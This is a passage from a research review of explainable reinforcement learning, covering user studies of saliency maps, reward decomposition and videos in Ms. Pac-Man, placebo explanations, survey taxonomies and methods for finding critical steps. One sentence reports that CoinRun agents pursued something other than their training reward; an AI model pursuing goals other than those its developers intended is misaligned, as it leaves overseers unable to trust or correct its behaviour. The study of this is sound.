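Each question concerned one agent's decision in one frame of the game, and participants chose the agent's goal from the four. They saw one of these explanations at a time:

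- Video: a clip of what the agent did in a similar situation during training.
- Predicted rewards: a text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps.
- Next action: a sentence describing what the agent is about to do.
- Saliency map: a SARFA map, which highlights what sets the chosen action apart from the others.

The researchers recruited 100 participants online. Each participant answered four questions about each kind of explanation, in random order, which gave 400 answers per kind.

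| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 1 of 4 correct | People with 3 or 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

The last row shows what 100 people would score on average if they chose at random. The results for saliency maps match it almost exactly.

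Towers and colleagues conclude that only the videos beat guessing for every goal. With predicted rewards, participants also gave more correct answers overall than luck would explain (140, where guessing would give about 100), but much of this gain came from a single goal.

### Which goals people confused

When participants saw charts of predicted rewards, their accuracy was 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life and close to 25% for the others. Only that agent predicted negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. The charts probably contained enough information to identify the other agents too. An agent rewarded for surviving should predict a steady 0.5 at each step, while one that eats dots should predict separate rewards of 1. The low scores may therefore be due more to how participants read the charts than to what the charts contained.

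When shown descriptions of the next action, participants identified the surviving agent's goal most accurately, at 46.5%. But they chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers, and anyone who chose it that often without reading the descriptions would be right about that agent 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

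Accuracy with the videos ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. Participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they recognised it. They also chose the pill-and-ghost agent in 28 of 100 answers about the agent that tried to die, perhaps because running into a ghost looks like hunting it.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from those networks use. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it, because random guessing would make the most common answer wrong for all four agents about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32).

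### Confidence without accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. After each kind of explanation, they rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. The table combines the answers marked "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Share of confident answers | Accuracy of confident answers | Understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
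| Predicted rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a description of its next action as from a video, but they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the description. Predicted rewards came second in accuracy but had the lowest rating. A developer choosing by rating would therefore pick the description over the predicted rewards, even though people were more accurate with the predicted rewards.

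Confidence was somewhat informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For descriptions of the next action, Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose. That trend depends on 9 answers at one end of the scale and 48 at the other, while accuracy at the three levels in between stayed at about 29%.

### Whether the test was fair

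SARFA and the description of the next action each explain a single decision, and neither is meant to reveal a goal. Agents with different goals often make the same move. If there are dots on the left and a ghost on the right, an agent that eats dots and an agent that tries to survive will probably both go left, so no description of that move can distinguish them. Towers and colleagues do not estimate how well an ideal reader could have done with one frame, so the score of 22.5% does not show that SARFA fails to explain single decisions.

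The Ms. Pac-Man study is still a reasonable test of how people use saliency maps, since most of the claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed used the maps to explain an agent's behaviour. The maps are more helpful for identifying what an agent looks at. In an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, one agent relied on added pixels that revealed the expert's move. Of the students who watched ordinary video, 67.7% thought this agent mainly used the ball. After seeing the saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the pixels.

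The videos also had the advantage of showing many moves instead of one. A plain recording of the agent playing on from the same frame might have worked just as well, but the study did not include one, so it is unclear how much the method's search for similar training situations helped.

The participants were also lay people, and they took a median of 14 minutes to finish the survey, or less than a minute per question. There were no attention checks after the introduction. Several participants commented that the task or the explanations confused them. People who took longer tended to do better (a correlation of 0.325), although this does not prove that more time would have helped the others. A developer who spent an afternoon studying hundreds of frames might do much better.

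Finally, the survey counted the reward each agent was trained on as its goal. The CoinRun agents show that an agent can pursue something other than its training reward. If one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents did this, a participant who correctly described its behaviour would have been marked wrong.

Even so, lay people could not identify the goal from one saliency map but were confident in about half of their answers. Anyone who wants to give users such maps for this purpose needs evidence that more frames or better instructions would solve the problem.

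### Splitting the predicted return by type of reward

Reward decomposition is better suited to questions about goals. Instead of learning one action value Q(s, a), the agent learns a separate value for each type of reward c, and adds them up to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A chart can then show each part as a bar. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent has to choose between left and right:

| Type of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
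|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ghosts | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Dying | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| **Total** | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The agent goes left because the extra dots and lower danger outweigh the ghosts it could eat on the right. Only the differences in the last column affect the choice, so if both values for dying were 10 lower, the bars would look alarming but the agent would still go left.

The agent adds up these values to choose its action, so the bars show the values used in the decision, not a later reconstruction. They show which rewards the agent expects, but not which state features it uses to predict them. Someone also has to divide the reward into meaningful types before training. Dividing the reward would not have helped in CoinRun, because the coin was its only source.

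Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared reward bars with saliency maps. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack one of the objects on the map at each decision. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. The agent learned six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort. To make the saliency maps, they changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much each bar changed.

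In a two-hour laboratory session, 124 people with no training in AI watched the agent play. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four points, including whether participants understood that the agent tries to maximise its score.

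The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). People who saw bars, with or without maps, wrote better descriptions than those who saw no bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also seemed to help people notice different things. Only eight participants realised that the agent expected penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had learned these expectations during training, when it sometimes acted at random and hit friends. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

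Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of overload. The timeouts are better evidence, because participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

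A longer report on the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), adds that people who saw bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only maps. It also notes that the comparison was flawed because the group with both explanations could view four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps had one. The combined group therefore did not receive just the other two groups' explanations together.

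### Reward bars in Ms. Pac-Man

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward bars in Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents, one that preferred dots, one that preferred energy pills and one that preferred blue ghosts. The 159 participants saw five situations per agent, either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. They judged which of two rewards the agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. Participants who saw the bars were right significantly more often (p < 0.001).

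This shows that lay people can learn something about an agent's goal from a few frames if the explanation directly addresses the question. The bars almost reveal the answer, which Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge when they suggest that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. Participants still had difficulty identifying subtle preferences: only 31% of those in the best group recognised that the ghost-hunting agent valued blue ghosts above dots, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

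Counterfactual images show a small change to the frame that would make the agent act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that takes a detour to a pill. If the agent would take the direct route with a ghost removed from the frame, it was probably avoiding that ghost. In the paper's user study, its images helped people analyse agents' strategies better than an earlier counterfactual method did.

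Towers and colleagues cite both studies as further cases in which people performed poorly but were highly confident. This omits the main result of Septon and colleagues' study, that the bars improved performance. But participants' confidence and satisfaction hardly reflected the improvement, so the study does support the point that people's ratings are a poor guide to what they have understood.

### Measuring what people can do with an explanation

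Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure how an explanation changes what people do. Ratings show whether people like an explanation, but not whether it helps them find a fault or work with an agent. For debugging, they suggest asking people to predict one of the following:

- the agent's next action
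- its overall goal
- its goal for the next few steps
- a change to the state that would make it act differently

Each task has drawbacks. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but an episode may contain thousands of actions, and the explanation can't mention the action people have to predict. Testing goals requires several agents with different rewards. The last task comes closest to testing whether people know which features a policy relies on, but finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computation.

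Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, though this group could get a plain description of the next action. By that standard, the descriptions in the Ms. Pac-Man study are the baseline. Only the videos were clearly better, and the saliency maps scored lower. Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a supplement, partly because people who are confident but wrong may be worse off than people with no explanation.

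Good performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation marks showed. The videos helped people recognise goals but did not show which features the policies used. A method that claims to identify those features has to pass tests on the network as well as with people.

People's ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps them. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinate. A new kind of summary improved their answers, but they showed only a limited preference for it over a flowchart, perhaps because flowcharts were familiar.

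### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation sounds like a reason but adds no information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested such explanations with chess puzzles. When participants made a mistake during practice, a computer recommended the best move. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the experiment tests how people respond to explanations rather than any method for generating them.

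All groups then solved new puzzles without help. The score, 1/√(moves × seconds), was higher for solutions that took fewer moves and less time. It averaged 0.129 for the group that had received useful reasons, 0.102 for the placebo group and 0.110 for the group that had received recommendations alone. Useful reasons led to significantly higher scores than placebos (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher scores than recommendations alone. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in their ratings of how well the computer explained its moves.

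Shymanski and colleagues expected placebo explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, and their abstract says that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. Their data do not support this. With only about 30 people per group, the lack of a difference in ratings also does not show that the groups were equally satisfied. They discarded 163 of 371 test attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which could have changed the comparison if one group had more of them.

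The narrower result is still useful because test scores differed between useful and empty reasons, while ratings did not. A study like the one on Ms. Pac-Man could easily add a similar control by giving some participants a saliency map from an unrelated frame or from a network with random weights. If they felt as confident as participants who saw the real map, their confidence would not depend on anything the map revealed about the agent.

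## How mature explainable reinforcement learning is

In several of the cases so far, a later test showed that a published interpretation was wrong or too broad. This may reflect mistakes in individual papers, or explainable reinforcement learning as a whole may still be immature. The most detailed evidence on the second possibility comes from Saulières's October 2026 survey of over 250 papers. Saulières builds on 12 earlier surveys and concludes that the field needs more comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and better user interfaces. The survey only includes papers up to 2024, so it can't show whether the field has improved since then.

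### Three ways to classify the same methods

Saulières found no agreement on how to classify explanation methods, and proposed sorting them by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how they explain it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) groups methods under feature importance, the learning process and environment, and long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by whether they explain the agent's model, its reward, its states or its task.

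The table shows where each survey puts four methods. EDGE, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), looks for the moments in a game that mattered most for the result.

| Method | Saulières | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | sequence: important elements | learning process and environment: reward | states: past trajectory |
| Saliency maps | action: feature importance | feature importance | states: current observation |
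| Reward decomposition | action: expected outcome | learning process and environment: reward | reward |
| VIPER | policy: surrogate | feature importance: converted policy | agent's model: self-explainable |

The three surveys disagree mostly about how to label EDGE, since they describe it in much the same way. The disagreement about VIPER, the algorithm that copies a network into a decision tree, is more serious. Qing and colleagues define a self-explainable model as one that is readable throughout training, but VIPER produces its tree only after a network has finished training. The tree and the network may rely on different features, so treating the tree as the agent's own reasoning would be the mistake that the Pong case illustrates.

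Qing and colleagues criticise Milani and colleagues' categories for overlapping and say their own avoid ambiguity. But Qing and colleagues' tables list one method, a tree that approximates Q-values with a linear model at each leaf, as both a self-explainable model and a way to explain states. Some overlap is probably unavoidable because one method can answer several questions, but it does little harm if each paper states which question it answers.

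The lack of an agreed definition matters more, because the definition determines which tests count. Qing and colleagues cite one definition that measures explainability by how well people understand an agent's decisions, and another by how consistently people can predict them. Prediction is not enough, because someone who wrongly believes that the heater with two sensors follows sensor B will still predict its behavior perfectly as long as B copies A.

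### Scoring explanations without known answers

An image classifier can be scored against correct labels, but nobody has a list of the features that a trained policy really uses. Researchers have to use indirect measures instead. Qing and colleagues group these into six kinds and record which ones each paper used. For the 31 methods they list as explaining states, which include saliency maps and Shapley values, the counts are:

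| Kind of evidence | Methods out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of example cases | 30 |
| Tests of whether people can predict the agent | 5 |
| Tests of fidelity to the agent | 3 |

Qing and colleagues themselves call case descriptions an informal measure. One of the three methods with a fidelity test is EDGE.

Some of the measures also need work. To score people's predictions, Qing and colleagues give the formula Σ|a_pred − a_RL|² / N, where a_pred is the predicted action, a_RL is the agent's action and N is the number of predictions. They call this a hit rate, but it is zero when every prediction is right. If left is numbered 0, staying put 1 and right 2, confusing left with right also counts four times as much as confusing left with staying put.

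Saulières describes four metrics that Rosenfeld proposed in 2021: the difference in performance between a model and its surrogate, the surrogate's simplicity, the number of elements in the explanation, and the explanation's stability. A small, stable surrogate tree that follows the opponent's paddle in Pong could score well on all four, even if the original network followed the ball.

Another test in the survey, by Wäldchen and colleagues, uses the game Connect Four. A player sees only the squares that an explanation method marks as important, and the researchers measure how often the player wins. This tests whether the marked squares are useful for playing well. An accurate explanation of a weak agent could therefore score badly, because it would mark the irrelevant squares that the agent relies on.

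Shared benchmarks are one response to the complaint that researchers use different tests. Xiong and colleagues released one in 2024 for methods that score features. According to Saulières, it provides environments, ready-made explanation methods, and measures of fidelity, stability and computation time. This makes methods easier to compare, but a fidelity score doesn't check an explanation against a known correct answer. In Huber and colleagues' tests, whether SARFA beat random maps depended on whether they hid pixels with black or with noise. A benchmark that standardised either choice would rank methods consistently, but it wouldn't show which choice gave the right ranking.

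Milani and colleagues therefore recommend environments where the correct answer is known. For methods that produce decision trees, for example, they suggest simple tasks that a tree can solve optimally, so that researchers can check whether a method finds such a tree. This tests whether the method can find a good policy, not whether it can explain an existing one.

A feature-importance method could be tested on a policy that people can read, such as one of the short Python programs that play Atari games. The method would query the program without seeing its code, and researchers would know the correct list of features from reading the code. Greydanus and colleagues did something similar when they added pixels that revealed the expert's move, but they couldn't be sure that their network used nothing else. Readable policies are simpler than most networks, so success on them would not guarantee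 success elsewhere, but failure would be a good reason not to trust a method on a larger network.

### Few comparisons and few user studies

Of the 238 papers that Saulières considers directly about explaining agents, 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method. The number that include a user study is also 55. In 2022, Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of 49 papers (24%). The two surveys chose their papers differently, and the later one includes older work, but the figures don't suggest that user studies have become more common.

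The low number of comparisons is partly excusable because many methods serve different purposes, as saliency maps and decision trees do. But methods that score features for a single action are direct alternatives, and a developer choosing among them needs to know which is most faithful.

Comparisons between different kinds of explanation can still be useful when people have the same task. Pierson and colleagues used a study of this kind to compare ways of explaining a whole policy. One was HIGHLIGHTS, which shows clips of states where the choice of action makes a large difference. It measures this as

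I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

They also tested HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps, graphs that summarise the agent's behaviour, and graphs with saliency maps.

A user study is hard to replace when an explanation method is meant to help people. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who saw saliency maps identified the agent's goal no better than chance. Saulières thinks that every explanation method should have at least one user study, but this is too strict. People's judgements can't establish that an explanation is faithful, and some explanations are meant only for a program that uses them to improve the agent.

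The total of 55 also combines studies with very different participants. An influential scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguishes tests with experts on their real task from tests with lay people on a simpler one. Lay people are easier to recruit, but their results may not apply well to an engineer who has weeks to investigate an agent and can run experiments on it.

### Which moments decided the outcome

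Another criticism is that researchers have borrowed methods from image classification that ignore time. Unlike a classifier's label, an agent's action affects what happens next. If a Pong agent misses the ball, a saliency map of that frame may show that it was reacting to the ball correctly. The mistake may have come 20 frames earlier, when the agent moved its paddle too far away.

Milani and colleagues observe that many explanation methods treat the state as a classifier's input and the action as its label. In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) object that methods adapted for reinforcement learning neglect the short-term and long-term consequences of actions. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain an action and only 13 that explain a sequence of events, and attributes this imbalance to the influence of classifier research.

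The figure of 13 overstates the neglect. Saulières also counts 31 works that explain single actions by their expected outcomes, such as future states or rewards. Clips like those from HIGHLIGHTS also show behaviour over time, but the survey classes them as explanations of a policy. Its table of works on sequences also omits StateMask, a 2023 method for finding decisive moments.

EDGE, the earlier of the two methods, needs only recordings of an agent's games. It works in four steps:

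1. It collects many episodes, each with its states, actions and final reward.
2. A recurrent network turns the state and action at each time step into a list of numbers.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, assigns each time step t a value fₜ. It takes into account both how similar the time steps are and how similar the whole episodes are.
4. A linear regression predicts the final reward y from these values.

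For an episode with T steps, the prediction is

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weight wₜ gives the importance of step t. In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so the method gives the fiftieth step the same rank in every game. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues also include steps that correlate strongly with the top-ranked ones.

A step can help predict the result without having decided it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. By then the agent may have had no way to reach it. The regression alone can't tell whether a different action would have changed the result, so Guo and colleagues tested this directly. They replayed a recorded game up to the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps, took random actions during that run, and let the agent finish the game. Their score is

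log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where l is the length of the run, d is the change in the final reward and d_max is the largest possible change. Lower is better. If random actions over 10 steps of a 200-step game turn a win into a loss, the score is ln 0.05 − ln 1 = −3.0. If it takes 40 steps to do the same, the score is −1.6. EDGE had the best scores in Pong and in two games with simulated bodies, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

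Next they looked for steps that were important across 2,000 winning games, and forced the agent to act randomly at the top 30 in new games. They also tried to repair the agent by replaying lost games with random actions at five critical steps. They stored any actions that led to a win, and had the agent use them whenever it met nearly the same state again. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, for EDGE and four other ways of finding important steps.

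| Game | Random actions, EDGE | Random actions, other methods | Repair, EDGE | Repair, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 to −19.9 | +2.8 | −3.7 to +1.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 to −29.3 | +2.9 | +0.4 to +1.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 to −7.1 | +1.2 | +0.6 to +1.2 |

With random actions, EDGE is clearly better only in Pong. In the other two games, its lead over the best alternative is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also has no control group with random actions at 30 randomly chosen steps, so we cannot tell how much of the damage depends on choosing the right steps. The repairs helped very little. Knowing when an agent went wrong does not show what it should have done instead, so the researchers had to search for better actions by trial and error.

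The most interesting result for feature reliance comes from a version of You-Shall-Not-Pass in which the opponent makes the runner fall by falling down itself. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at the steps that EDGE marked as critical in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points when other methods chose the steps. The runner's policy therefore relied on its observations of the opponent at those steps, and this made it lose more often. Hiding the opponent throughout the game might have worked just as well, but they didn't include this in the comparison.

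*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the critical steps in an agent's play. It trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones, but only where this does not reduce the agent's performance. The steps where the second network leaves the agent in control are the critical ones. Cheng and colleagues report that this method is more faithful than earlier ones and also helps to repair policies.

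This approach deals better with steps that reveal the result without deciding it, because random actions do no harm once the result is settled. It could still mislead when one step can substitute for another. Suppose an agent passes a key twice and can pick it up either time. The second network must leave the agent in control on one of these passes, and that pass would look critical and the other unimportant, even though either would do.

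*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu et al., 2023) introduces a third method, the Deep State Identifier, which needs only videos of the agent. It trains a network to predict the return from a video, then masks parts of the video to find the states the prediction depends on. Like EDGE's regression, it explains a prediction of the result, so it needs a separate test in the game to check whether those states affect the actual result.

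*RICE* (2024) uses an improved version of StateMask to continue an agent's training. It restarts training from a mixture of critical states and ordinary starting states, and rewards the agent for exploring from there. It includes the ordinary states to keep the agent from overfitting to the critical ones. The training procedure uses the explanation directly, so no one has to read it, and one can judge it by whether the agent improves.

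None of these methods identifies the features behind an action, so they complement saliency maps and Shapley values. The action of a policy without memory depends only on the current state, so a test of which features it relies on can safely ignore earlier and later states. Time matters more when choosing which states to test. In Pravetz's Go experiments, the most common concept affected the result far less than a rarer one, so a test on randomly chosen states could easily miss the decisions that matter.

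### Beyond small games

Much of the evidence comes from Atari games, grid worlds and other simulators. This is partly a strength, because simulators let researchers build the situations a test needs, but building those situations is the hardest part of testing, and simulators make it unusually easy. Saulières notes that most methods for scoring features produce saliency maps, which only suit agents that receive images.

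Plenty of software is available. Guo and colleagues have published the code for EDGE, Qing and colleagues maintain a public collection of code for many other methods, and Saulières describes five visual toolkits. One of these, PolicyExplainer, combines eight tools that show, among other things, which features influenced an action. The other four are meant to help experts debug.

An explanation that changed what a developer did is stronger evidence of maturity than available software. Rosynski and colleagues found two programming errors using saliency maps, and Delfosse and colleagues retrained their Pong agent after reading its decision tree. However, in both cases the researchers were also the developers, and the agents played games. A stronger example would be an operator who changed or withdrew an agent in everyday use because of an explanation, and was later proved right.

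The most capable agents of 2026 are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning. Their state is text, which can include instructions, documents, the results of earlier commands and the agent's own notes. Results from Atari agents are not evidence of how well explanation methods work on these models, and a survey that stops at 2024 misses the latest work on them. The definition of reliance still applies, but testing for reliance raises different problems.

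Suppose such an agent is repairing a program and decides to edit a particular file. To test whether it relies on a certain error message, one could change the message and measure how the probability of that edit changes. The altered text would usually still look like ordinary text, so impossible inputs are less of a concern than with Atari frames. Duplicates are a greater concern, because the same error may appear in a log, a user's complaint and the agent's notes, and removing any one of them may have no effect, as with the either-sensor heater. One could remove several passages at once, but 40 passages have about a trillion possible combinations.

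Because the agent writes notes, researchers also have to distinguish direct effects from total effects. If they change the log but keep the notes the agent wrote after reading the original, they measure only the log's direct effect on the next action. To measure the total effect, they would have to restart the agent with the altered log and let it write new notes, which might lead it to take a different series of actions. The action is also harder to define than a move in Pong, because an edit can be hundreds of words long and many different wordings can have the same result. Researchers therefore have to decide which edits count as the same action before they measure anything.
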